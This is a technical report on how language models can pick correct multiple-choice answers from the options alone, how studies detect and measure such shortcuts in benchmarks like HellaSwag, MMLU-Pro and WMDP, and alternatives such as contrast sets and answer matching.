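Pavel Chizhov and colleagues found that models prompted with only the answer options scored up to 70% on HellaSwag, so they filtered out faulty items to make GoldenSwag. Models prompted this way scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scored higher, at 93% compared with 87%.

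This is probably because filtering selects among existing items and does not rewrite them. HellaSwag takes its correct endings from real texts, while a language model wrote the distractors. If model-written endings have a recognisable style, every item left after filtering still contains it. A prompted model may have no information about which style goes with the correct answer in this benchmark, but a classifier can learn this quickly from labelled examples.

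The filter may even have made correct options easier to recognise. Balepur and colleagues estimate that it cut the share of items with more than one correct option from 18% to 4%, and the share with noticeable differences in option length from 52% to 43%. It also raised the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options from 68% to 79%. When two options are both correct, a classifier that recognises correct options can only pick one at random, so removing these items should raise its score. This explanation fits the estimates, but testing it would require new distractors for the same items.

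### Why a classifier gives only a lower bound

Any classifier may miss clues that a better one would find. For items with two options, an exact formula gives the highest score any guesser could achieve.

Suppose A and B are correct equally often. Let P(x) be the probability of seeing a particular pair of options x when A is correct, and Q(x) the probability of seeing the same pair when B is correct. The best possible guesser answers A when P(x) is larger and B when Q(x) is larger. Its accuracy is

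½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x))

The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them. Since P and Q each add up to 1, the accuracy becomes

½ (1 + ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|) = (1 + TV) / 2

TV stands for *total variation distance*, which is ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. It is 0 when the options contain no clue to which one is correct, and 1 when they always reveal it. For example, suppose each pair has one long and one short option, and the long one is correct 70% of the time. Then A is the long option with probability 0.7 when A is correct and 0.3 when B is correct. TV is ½ (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, so the best accuracy is (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 70%, the same as always picking the long option.

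No classifier can beat the best possible guesser, so with two options, an accuracy of *a* means that TV is at least 2*a* − 1, apart from sampling noise. The 83% accuracy on TruthfulQA v2 therefore puts TV at 0.66 or more. The formula is different for ten options, but a classifier's accuracy is still a lower bound on the best guesser's, and a better classifier might get more than 41% on MMLU-Pro.

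Chandak and colleagues encountered this limit when they repeated the experiment with DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model. DeBERTa did about as well as Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA v2, MMLU and HellaSwag, but on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA it scored no better than it would have by always giving the same letter. Someone who had tried only DeBERTa might have concluded that these two ten-option benchmarks contained no clues.

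As with keyword classifiers, a high score from the answer options alone can also reflect knowledge of chemistry. Anyone who knows some chemistry can reject a distractor such as "Helium is a metal" without seeing the question.

### Distractors written by language models

Writing good distractors is slow, so benchmark developers increasingly leave it to language models. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to raise the number of options from four to ten. This lowered the chance level from 25% to 10%, but Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

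The classifier may have reached 41% by recognising the six options that GPT-4 Turbo added. Discarding those and guessing among the other four would give 25%. If the four contain the same clues as the options in MMLU, a rough estimate of its score is 39%. The closeness of the two figures could be a coincidence, because MMLU-Pro also drops many MMLU items and adds questions from other sources. Even so, extra distractors do not make guessing harder for a test-taker who can recognise them.

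Mixed authorship cannot be the whole explanation. YourBench, a tool that generates tests from documents, has a language model write the question, the correct option and the distractors. The classifier still reached 61% on YourBench's imitation of MMLU. So a model may also word its correct options differently from its wrong ones, for example by keeping the correct ones closer to the source document.

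Balepur and colleagues used prompted models to look for shortcuts in the same benchmarks and found no increase, flagging 12% of items in each. This doesn't contradict the trained classifier's result, since the prompted models had no labelled examples from which to learn GPT-4 Turbo's style, and the researchers did not count items where the models had correctly inferred the question. They did find worse distractors in MMLU-Pro. The share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a distractor that was also correct rose from 10% to 22%. Implausible distractors make guessing easier, but correct ones lower the scores of models that would otherwise get the item right, so the drop in average accuracy from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro is not all due to harder questions.

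Zotos and colleagues compared distractors written by people and by models for the same questions, which came from SciQ and from university exams in biopsychology and immunopharmacology. Five models received each question with its correct answer and wrote new distractors. The models often wrote the same distractors as one another, but seldom the ones people had written. If this holds more widely, a classifier that learns to spot one model's distractors could also spot some of another's.

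They also found a clue that a human editor would probably miss. For each item, they retrieved the five Wikipedia passages closest in meaning to all the options together, then measured each option's prevalence by counting how many of the five were closest to it. On the original SciQ items, the correct answer was the most prevalent option 34% of the time, against 25% by chance. On the three exam sets, the gain over chance was 0.9 to 5.9 percentage points. When 106 people judged which option most of the public would recognise, their choices did not follow prevalence in Wikipedia, and for some question sets they tended to choose less prevalent options.

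The size and direction of this clue depended on which model wrote the distractors. The correct SciQ answer was the most prevalent option 38% to 39% of the time with distractors from three Qwen models, but only 20% of the time with distractors from Gemma 4 and 19% with those from GPT-OSS. A developer who checks one model's distractors therefore cannot assume that the result holds for another's.

### Checks on new science benchmarks

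Some developers of science benchmarks now check for such clues before release. *SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assembles tests for a requested topic in chemistry or healthcare. It selects existing questions and answers, and a language model adds distractors. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 rate how well the distractors in 500 of these items resisted elimination by superficial cues, and the average rating was 8.7 out of 10. When Claude was given only the options and a simplified question, without the supporting scientific context, its accuracy was 22%, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing.

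The 22% is good evidence that a strong model does not spot the answer unaided. But the model saw a version of the question, so this is not a choices-only score, and it was prompted rather than trained. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between prompting and training was 18 points, so Gu and colleagues' items could still contain clues that a classifier would learn from examples. Each finished test has at most 100 items, which is too few to train a classifier. But the system draws on about two million questions and answers, so its developers could generate several thousand extra items, train a classifier on their options and see how well it does on the tests they release.

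## When success without the question is a fault

Choices-only accuracy is the share of items a model gets right when it sees only the options. Researchers often take a high value as a sign that shortcuts have raised the model's ordinary score. Spelled out, the argument goes:

1. The model gets many items right without the question.
2. It must therefore be using a shortcut.
3. It uses the same shortcut when it can see the question.
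4. Its ordinary score is therefore too high.

*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) describes the usual worry that shortcuts let models guess answers they don't know, which leads to overestimates of accuracy. That can happen, but steps 2 and 3 each need their own evidence.

### How often models succeed without the question

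*Artifacts or Abduction* was the first study to report that language models can choose correct answers without seeing the question when given only a few examples in the prompt and no training on the benchmark. They beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer in 11 of 12 cases, and larger models tended to do better.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, ran a similar experiment on 12 newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They drew 1,000 items each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a set of school science questions. Each model answered with and without the question, both directly and after step-by-step reasoning. Every model scored well above chance from the options alone. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC this way, a kappa of about 0.41 with four options.

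Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was missing. The gains without the question were small. GPT-5 Mini went from 46.4% to 52.9% on ARC, and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 43.3% to 44.4%. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer added little. However the models use the options, they mostly don't need much reasoning to do it. They also seem fairly confident in their answers, since GPT-5 Mini still scored 48.5% when the researchers added "I don't know" as an option.

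When answering directly, three of the weaker models scored about the same on SuperGPQA with the question as without it. This is more worrying than a high choices-only score, because the question hardly helped them. With reasoning, the gap between the two scores widened noticeably.

### Strategies in the reasoning traces

To see how models choose answers without the question, the researchers read 180 *reasoning traces* (the text a model writes before its answer) from three models on ARC. One researcher sorted the traces by strategy. A second independently labelled 20 of them and agreed with the first in 93% of cases.

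| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | Needing energy to survive is true of all living things |
| Eliminating false options | Spiders eat insects, so an option in which they eat grass is wrong |
| Finding a pattern in the content | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | The item probably asks how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow clue | 1.5 is the only number with a 5 in it |

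A few traces fitted none of these because they did not support the answer that followed.

Only the last strategy in the table avoids using the knowledge that a science test is meant to measure. In one trace, the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminium as the only metal, then chose trees on the grounds that a school test was more likely to cover renewable resources. This was a guess, but it required some knowledge of resources. In another trace, the model chose the stem-and-leaf plot from four kinds of chart mainly because it is the least common, which required almost no understanding of data.

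Models tried to infer the question about as often when they failed as when they succeeded, but guessed much more accurately when they succeeded. Among ARC traces that included a guess, the guess matched the real question 83% of the time when the answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%. Using a shallow clue roughly halved the odds of a correct answer on ARC but made no significant difference on MMLU.

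The 83% is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the option a model favors also influences which question it proposes. Suppose a model chose "trees" for a bad reason and then generated a question to fit. That question would probably still be about renewable resources. Right answers would therefore tend to occur with right questions even if the inferred question had played no part in the choice.

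### Whether to believe the traces

A trace may not describe what produced the answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger checked this in three ways. Models mostly kept the same answer when they switched from answering directly to reasoning, so reasoning did not replace their usual method with an entirely different one. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could identify the model's chosen option from its trace. The researchers also altered the options of 42 items, for example by duplicating the correct option or replacing one with "banana", and the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

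The traces passed all three, and the researchers treat them as soft evidence, which seems about right. A model's trace could mention a banana among scientific purposes and still omit the model's preference for long options. We would also expect the trace and answer to agree if the model chose an option first and then wrote a justification.

Contamination is another possible explanation. A model that saw an item during training might recall the question when given the options, which would look like inference. No inferred question matched the original word for word, but a model can remember a question without reproducing it exactly. In the *BenchMarker* audit, Balepur and colleagues found 38% of their ARC sample online, so many of the items could have been in training data. Running the same experiment on newly written items would help separate memory from inference.

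### A chemistry item with a kitchen clue

Editing an item gives more direct evidence than reading a trace. In one ARC item, the task is to choose which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat, from a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The answer is the car engine, because it burns fuel. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it without seeing the question, and the stated reason in its trace was that the other three belong in a kitchen.

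Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the car engine with a gas stove. A stove also burns fuel, so the chemistry is the same, but all four options now belong in a kitchen. The model still picked the odd one out, switching to the glass bottle, which is wrong. Its stated reason was that the other three have to do with applying heat or preserving things.

This makes it likely that the kitchen clue produced the original success. It doesn't rule out memory, because a model that remembered "car engine" as the answer would also fail once that option was gone. It is also weak evidence of how Gemini 2.5 Pro answers the item when it can see the question. The item is still badly written, and exam writers have an old rule that would fix it, which is to make all the options the same kind of thing.

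### A rule that looks for the missing question

Balepur and colleagues built *BenchMarker* around the difference between guessing from a clue and working out the question. It flags an item for a shortcut only if models pick the right option without seeing the question and also fail to guess what the question was. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each try the item, and the majority result counts. A judge model marks a guessed question as correct if someone who knew its answer could probably answer the real one, even if the wording differs. With GPT-5 as the judge, the verdicts agreed with human labels 82% of the time (kappa of 0.61).

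The table compares this rule with the simpler one of counting every item that models solve from the options alone. The accuracy columns give the average for ten models that could see the question, first on the items in the group, then on the rest of the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Solved from options | Accuracy, these / rest | Flagged by the rule | Accuracy, these / rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 83% | 83% / 50% | 6% | 60% / 78% |
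| ARC | 55% | 90% / 85% | 6% | 85% / 88% |
| OpenBookQA | 51% | 90% / 84% | 21% | 86% / 87% |
| MMLU | 49% | 82% / 77% | 9% | 76% / 80% |
| SuperGPQA | 27% | 56% / 45% | 10% | 53% / 47% |
| All 12 benchmarks, pooled | 49% | 85% / 69% | 12% | 77% / 77% |

Models solved about half of the items from the options alone, but the rule flags only about an eighth. The share flagged depends on which model is used. On MMLU, the rule would flag 12% of items if only GPT-5 did the guessing and 16% if only Claude 4.5 Sonnet did.

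Models did much better on items they could solve without the question, which looks like score inflation. That advantage disappears in the pooled results under the stricter rule, although accuracy is still higher on flagged SuperGPQA items. Removing all flagged items did not change the ranking of the ten models, and GPT-5's score fell only from 87.8% to 87.7%.

But neither comparison measures how much shortcuts inflate scores, because the two groups of items may differ in difficulty, as with the keyword classifier. An item whose question is easy to guess is probably a standard exam question, while one whose question nobody can guess may be unusual or unclear. A clue could raise accuracy on these harder items just enough that the two groups score the same.

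The rule can also miss a shortcut, because its prompt has models pick an answer first and guess the question afterwards. In the item about basic solutions at the start of this report, a model could choose option C because it is the longest, then use its statement that acetate "leaves hydroxide ions behind" to guess correctly that the question was about basic solutions. The rule would then clear the item, even though the model had chosen option C for its length.

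Something like this may be happening on TruthfulQA. The rule flags only 6% of its items, but a small trained classifier found strong clues in the answer options of the benchmark's second version. *BenchMarker* may be right that large models can succeed without these clues, but a low flag rate is not evidence that the clues are absent.

### Whether a model ignores a question it can see

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, question whether a model that can succeed without the question must ignore it when it is there. They imagine a person who learns a task from examples that contain clues. The person has to use the clues if the relevant information is hidden, but may well do the task properly when all the information is available.

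For this reason, subtracting choices-only accuracy from ordinary accuracy doesn't give a corrected score. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option chemistry items right, including 50 that it can also get right from the options alone. If it uses the question every time, clues in the options have added nothing, and 80% is the proper score. If it instead relies on clues for all 50, then without them it would have to guess on those items and would get about 12 or 13 right, for a total of about 42%. The two scores alone don't show where in this range the proper score lies. Subtraction would give 30%, which is below the whole range.

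Srikanth and Rudinger tested the point on natural language inference, where a model decides how a second sentence relates to a first. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on data whose second sentences contain many clues to the answer. They then took examples that simple models could answer from such clues and rewrote the first sentence to change the right answer. In one example, the first sentence describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the second contradicts it by saying that she is riding the ox in a desert. The researchers removed the contradiction by changing the setting of the first sentence to the Sahara. A model that looks only at clues in the unchanged second sentence will still answer "contradiction", which is now wrong.

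RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited examples of this kind right, while a simple word-based classifier got 16%, so RoBERTa clearly used the first sentence. But the clues still affected it. When the right answer changed from "neither" to "implied", its accuracy was only 42%, and in a second set of 300 examples it sometimes gave the old answer with high confidence.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this kind of test to more tasks and datasets, with more mixed results. Depending on the task and the data, models that see the full input may still rely on clues in one part of it. So when a model succeeds with only the choices, it is sometimes right to infer that it relies on a shortcut, but we can only tell when by testing it with the question included.

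### Contrast sets

A *contrast set* is such a test. It consists of groups of items that differ in one respect that changes the right answer. In multiple choice, the items in a group have the same options but different questions. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) gives a pair with the options "the sun" and "rain". One question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the other asks which of the two increases moisture. A model that ignores the question chooses the same option both times, so it gets one right and one wrong.

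Any rule based only on the options scores 50% on such pairs, including rules that no researcher has thought of. If a model uses the question on a share *q* of the items and gets those right, and chooses from the options on the rest, its accuracy is

q + (1 − q) / 2

An accuracy of 80% would mean the model used the question 60% of the time. This is a simplification, since a model can use the question and still answer incorrectly.

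The method also works with more options if each is correct equally often. The acetate item could become a group of four by keeping its options and adding three questions: which compound gives an acidic solution, which is table salt, and which is an ingredient of gunpowder. Always choosing the longest option would then earn exactly 25%.

Writing such groups by hand is slow, so Balepur and Rudinger searched for pairs in six existing datasets of common sense and school science, with 7,611 questions in total:

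1. Link two items if the correct answer to each means nearly the same as a distractor in the other. For example, "rain" in one item can match "rainfall" in another.
2. Choose as many links as possible without using any item twice.
3. For each link, give both questions the same two options, which are their two correct answers.

This produced 820 questions in 410 pairs. Each answer had already served as a distractor for the other question in its pair, so the wrong options were plausible. Three doctoral students confirmed this by comparing 50 of the questions with randomly paired ones.

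The researchers then ranked 12 models on the original questions and on the contrast set. A model that owed its position to clues in the options should have dropped sharply, but no model did. They measured agreement between the rankings with *Kendall's tau*, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Tau was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.88 means that about 62 pairs kept their order and 4 swapped.

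This is good evidence that clues did not determine the ranking, but weaker evidence that they did not inflate the scores. If all 12 models gained ten points from clues, the ranking would stay the same and every score would be too high. Ruling that out would require checking how far each model's accuracy on the pairs exceeds 50% and how hard the paired items are.

The search also favours items with short options, because it can only pair an option if a distractor elsewhere means almost the same thing. Such a match is easy to find for "rain" but unlikely for a long option that contains its own explanation. A mined contrast set may therefore leave out many of the items with the most obvious length clues. The models were also fairly old, such as Llama 2 and the first Gemma, and none of the datasets tests advanced chemistry.

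An easier check is to pair each set of answer options with a question from another item. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) did this in 44 runs with small answer-choosing models built on top of language models. Accuracy averaged 24.2% with the shuffled questions, about chance, while the same runs reached up to 56.1% with the correct questions, so the choices clearly depended on the question. A model that never saw the question reached 28.1% on the test set, which suggests the options held only weak clues.

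Traces from reasoning models are consistent with these results. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger gave models the same items with the question included, shallow clues still appeared in some traces, but usually after the model had solved the item. On a question about a turtle's speed, for example, a model checked its answer against the fact that some options were too fast to be plausible, although the usual doubts about traces apply here too.

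### What the choice of wrong option reveals

Wrong answers are another way to tell whether models are guessing. If a model guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer, its errors would be spread evenly over the wrong options. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined which options 189 models preferred on 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. They found that which wrong option a model chooses depends strongly on its ability.

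They used a *nominal response model*, which psychologists developed for human tests. It gives each model an ability θ and each option *k* two numbers. One, *cₖ*, is how attractive the option is to a model of average ability. The other, *aₖ*, is how its attraction changes as ability rises. The probability of choosing option *k* is

P(k) = e^(aₖθ + cₖ) / Σⱼ e^(aⱼθ + cⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options. Fei and colleagues added terms for each model's confidence, its preference for positions such as A or B, and its habits when an item is too hard for it.

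In an invented example, the options for the question "Which compound gives a basic solution?" are sodium acetate, potassium nitrate and hydrogen chloride. Their values of *a* are 1, 0 and −1 respectively, and every *c* is 0.

| Ability θ | Sodium acetate (correct) | Potassium nitrate | Hydrogen chloride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| −1 | 9% | 24% | 67% |

When the stronger model is wrong, it chooses potassium nitrate 73% of the time. When the weaker model is wrong, it does so only 27% of the time and otherwise chooses hydrogen chloride, an acid. Ordinary scoring gives both errors zero, although one is a much worse chemistry mistake than the other.

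On the real data, accounting for the choice of distractor increased the average information an item gives about ability by 101%. That is like doubling the length of the test, which would cut the standard error of the ability estimate by about 29%. Fei and colleagues also estimated ability from wrong answers alone, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.943 with the ranking based on all answers.

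So errors are not mostly blind guesses, and a model that misses an item may still have partial knowledge of it. But the finding doesn't show that the knowledge is about the subject. The method estimates a single ability, which is whatever makes answers differ systematically between models. If better models were also better at spotting badly written distractors, their errors would follow a pattern for that reason too.

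A comparison with human judgements makes this less likely to be the full explanation. For 48 of the models, the ability estimates correlated at 0.920 with rankings based on people's preferences between free-form answers, compared with 0.866 for ordinary accuracy. Free-form answers offer no options to exploit, so the estimates must reflect more than skill at multiple choice. The estimates could still reflect general ability rather than ability in chemistry. The models also answered without step-by-step reasoning, and models that reason first may make different mistakes.

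## Removing guessable items and answer options

If models can pick the right option without seeing the question, developers can repair the test in two ways. They can delete the items that models guess correctly, or remove the options from every item and grade the answers that models write. Both repairs lower scores, but the loss of clues explains only part of each drop.

### Clues in a test of hazardous knowledge

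WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), released in March 2024, is a multiple-choice test of biology, chemistry and computer security with four options per item. The questions are meant to be harmless but close enough to dangerous knowledge to indicate whether a model has it. Researchers often use WMDP to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model, so they want a low score.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, found that the longest option was correct in 42% of the biology part's 1,273 items. Gemma 2B, a small language model, scored 44.0%, only slightly more than it would have scored by always choosing the longest option. Options such as "All of the above" were usually correct, and Gemma tended to choose them even when the researchers moved them to the top of the list, where they make no sense.

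To find the items that Gemma could answer without guessing, the researchers put the four options in all 24 possible orders and kept the 172 items that it got right every time. When they removed the question and showed only the options, Gemma still got 39 of the 172 right in all 24 orders, and 72 right in at least 20. Reordering reveals when a model guesses at random or favours option A, but not when it picks the longest option, because that option is the same in every order.

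### Deleting the items that three models guessed

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a version of the WMDP biology test with fewer guessable items. They wanted to know whether a model trained without texts on hazardous biology would lack the knowledge that WMDP covers. By their count, always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original test, so a model that knew nothing about the subject could still score far above the 25% expected from random guessing. (They may have measured length or handled ties differently from Farrell's group.)

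Researchers showed three models only the answer options from WMDP, without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. The researchers deleted the 405 items (31.81% of the test) that all three models got right and kept the other 868. Contamination is unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's success, since its reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023, before WMDP came out.

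Three models that guessed independently and at random would all be right on (1/4)³ = 1/64 of the items, or about 20. The three models tested were all right on 405, about 20 times as many. A stricter comparison uses the models' actual accuracies. If their successes were independent, all three would be right on 0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 = 14% of the items, or about 179. The actual count is more than twice that, so their successes were concentrated on particular items. That would happen if only some items had clues, but also if some had options that are easy to judge for anyone who knows biology.

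On the 868 remaining items, the three models' choices-only accuracies work out at about 34%, 29% and 27%, close to chance. These figures make the deletion look more thorough than it was, because the same models had picked the items to delete. If all items were equally guessable and each model were right on a random 52% of them, deleting the items that all three got right would remove no clues, yet each model's accuracy on the rest would fall to about 44%. A model that took no part in the selection would give a fairer estimate. Training a classifier on the remaining options would be an even harder test, which GoldenSwag failed after a similar clean-up.

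### What the deleted items measured

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One was trained on the full data. For the others, the researchers removed documents that contained at least two of about 6,000 specialist biology terms. The "strong filter" removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The "weak filter" differed only in the final phase of training, when a small classifier checked the flagged documents and let about half of them back in.

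| Training data | All 1,273 items | 405 deleted items | 868 remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

On the full test, both filtered models scored below the 46% obtained by always choosing the longest option, so their scores need not reflect any hazardous knowledge. On the remaining items, they still scored about six standard errors above chance. Either some relevant knowledge was left in the training data, or the remaining items still contain clues.

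O'Brien and colleagues take the gap between the deleted and the remaining items as confirmation that the original test has exploitable patterns. It does, but the filtered models' scores suggest that many of the deleted items also tested biology. Removing biology texts from the training data lowered accuracy on the deleted items by 24 points with the strong filter and 17 with the weak one, but by only about 9 on the remaining items. If the unfiltered model had solved the deleted items with rules that require no biology, such as choosing the longest option, removing those texts should have made little difference. This isn't conclusive, because a model may need to know a field's vocabulary to notice some of the clues.

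It does support an obvious objection to deleting items in this way, which is that some of them may be solvable from partial knowledge. Take an invented chemistry question, "Why does chlorine displace iodine from potassium iodide solution?", with these options:

> A. Chlorine is more reactive than iodine
> B. Chlorine is a solid at room temperature
> C. Iodine is a gas at room temperature
> D. Potassium is a non-metal

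Only option A is true, so anyone who knows the elements can choose it without seeing the question. Three good models would all do so, and the procedure would delete the item even though it tests some knowledge of chemistry. The *BenchMarker* rule keeps such an item if the models can also work out what the question was.

Whether the mistake is serious depends on what the test is for. If a developer wants to show that a model is good at chemistry, deleting items that take some knowledge makes the claim more cautious. But it makes a model look safer than it is when the aim is to show that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. It is therefore better to report results for both the full test and the remaining items, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Their main conclusion holds on both. Filtering the training data removed 42% to 46% of the gain over chance on the full test and 47% to 51% on the remaining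 items.

### A fill-in version

O'Brien and colleagues also turned 1,076 of the items into a fill-in test, often called a *cloze* test. The model sees the question alone, and a program calculates how likely the model is to continue with each of the four answers. For an answer made of *n* tokens (words or word fragments) t₁ to tₙ, the score is

(1/n) Σ ln P(tᵢ | question, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The program picks the answer with the highest score, so chance accuracy is still 25%. The model processes each answer separately, so it can't compare them to find the odd one out.

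Dividing by *n* is necessary because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, which would favor short answers. But it can overcorrect. Suppose a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and a three-token answer has 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The short answer is more probable, at 0.20 against 0.16, but the long one has the higher average log probability, at −0.61 against −0.80. Dividing by *n* can therefore favor long answers with predictable endings, so length may still influence the result.

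The filtered models scored at about chance on this version. This is some evidence that they lacked the knowledge, though the format itself can also cause a low fill-in score. When Chandak and colleagues used the format on hard mathematics problems, the results were almost unrelated to whether the model could solve them. The format probably works better for recalled facts, which don't require the written working it leaves out.

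O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models did badly on multiple-choice questions because the filter had removed exam-like documents. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained the listed biology terms. Both models gained only about two points on the 868 items and the filtered one remained well behind, so lack of practice with the format is unlikely to explain the filtered models' low scores.

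### Claims that a model has lost knowledge

Clues in the answer options can make successful *unlearning* look like a failure. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses chosen facts. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, tested unlearning methods, then retrained the model on other facts from the same field to see whether the lost ones came back. On the computer security part of WMDP, accuracy rose again on 21 items but not on 7. The correct option was the longest in 52% of the 21 and 14% of the 7, so Sondej and Yang suspect that the model had partly relearned how to guess.

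These percentages stand for 11 items and 1 item. A difference at least this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The researchers also measured length only after a language model had looked at the same items and suggested that the correct answers tended to be more detailed. Their suspicion is plausible, but the difference is weak evidence for it. They had already left out items with answers of 60 characters or more for a different reason, which limits how long an answer can be but still allows one option to be longer than the rest.

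A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is more suggestive. They had a language model rewrite biology papers to make their contents false, then trained their models on these texts, hoping to replace true knowledge with false. But the filtered models' WMDP scores often went up. False texts should not teach correct answers, unless the rewriting left some true statements in. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the test.

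A model can also score low on a test while still having the knowledge it needs to answer. After Farrell and colleagues applied a standard unlearning method to Gemma 2B, the model chose option A on 62% of the items, up from 25%. A model that always chose A would score about 25% on a test with balanced answers, whatever it knew. The researchers therefore also tested the altered models on unrelated subjects, where a general loss of skill at multiple choice would show up.

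A test without answer options can't establish on its own that unlearning removed knowledge from a model either. Sondej and Yang found that one type of unlearning greatly reduced the model's ability to produce an answer but not its ability to recognise it in a list. Someone who ran only a free-form test would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. To support a claim of removal, researchers should show that the model does badly on the removed material in both formats and still does well on other subjects.

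### How answer matching works

Chandak and colleagues propose a way to grade free answers that they call *answer matching*:

1. Give the model the question without the options. It can reason as it likes, but it has to mark its final answer.
2. Give a second model, the matcher, the question, the reference answer and the final answer.
3. Ask the matcher whether the final answer covers everything in the reference answer. The wording can differ and the answer can be more specific, so "Labrador" matches "dog". Numbers have to agree to within 1%.
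4. Report the share of items that match.

The matcher is instructed only to compare the response with the reference answer. It therefore needs less knowledge than a *judge* model, which sees the question and the response but no reference answer, and in effect has to solve the problem itself.

Without the answer options for the nitrogen expansion item, Gemma 3 27B again left out the surroundings and answered 2.89 J/K, where the reference answer is 0 J/K. Removing the options took away both the missing unit that gave the item away and the chance of a lucky guess. But the 1% rule doesn't handle a reference answer of 0 well. It divides the difference between the model's answer and the reference answer by their mean, so any positive answer, even 0.001, has an error of 200%, and a correct answer gives 0/0. The matcher has to handle such cases sensibly without the formula.

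### Checking the matcher against true grades

To find out which method gives the right grades, Chandak and colleagues first used MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check by rule. They took the hardest level, for which a multiple-choice version also exists, and tested Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. They measured agreement with the program's grades by *Scott's pi*:

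π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which two sets of grades agree, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If a share *p* of the answers is graded correct in one set and a share *q* in the other, then Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)², where m = (p + q)/2.

Cohen's kappa has the same form as pi, but for two graders its chance agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The choice between them matters when a grader is too generous. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are correct. One grader marks 50 as correct and makes 15 mistakes in each direction. Another marks 80 as correct, including all 50 that are. Both graders agree with the truth on 70 answers and have a kappa of 0.40, but pi is 0.40 for the balanced grader and 0.34 for the generous one.

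| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Fill-in test | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Each option judged true or false on its own | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as matcher | 0.98 |

Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) graded much better with the reference answer than DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) did without it.

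Judging the options one at a time put Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at about 50%, close to the roughly 52% from answer matching. But its pi was only 0.43, so the two methods often gave the model credit for different items even though their average scores were similar.

The 0.26 for multiple choice means that choosing the right option was a poor guide to whether the model could produce the answer. Marking errors explain little of this, since a program can mark chosen options with nearly no error. In 85% of the mismatches, the model got the item right with options and wrong without them, which suggests that the format matters a great deal. But the comparison also puts multiple choice at a disadvantage. The judge and the matcher grade the same written response that the program graded, while the multiple-choice answer comes from a separate attempt, and even two free-form attempts at a hard problem won't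 always agree. Comparing two free-form attempts would show how much of the low figure comes from using separate attempts.

No program can supply the true grades for answers in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded responses from GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B by hand, using web searches and calculators. They graded 800 responses to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They kept only questions that had a single correct answer and that both considered specific enough to answer without options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

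On both sets, the larger DeepSeek and Llama matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. The small Qwen3 matchers came close. Judges without the reference answer did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. In more than 80% of their errors, the strongest judges accepted a wrong answer.

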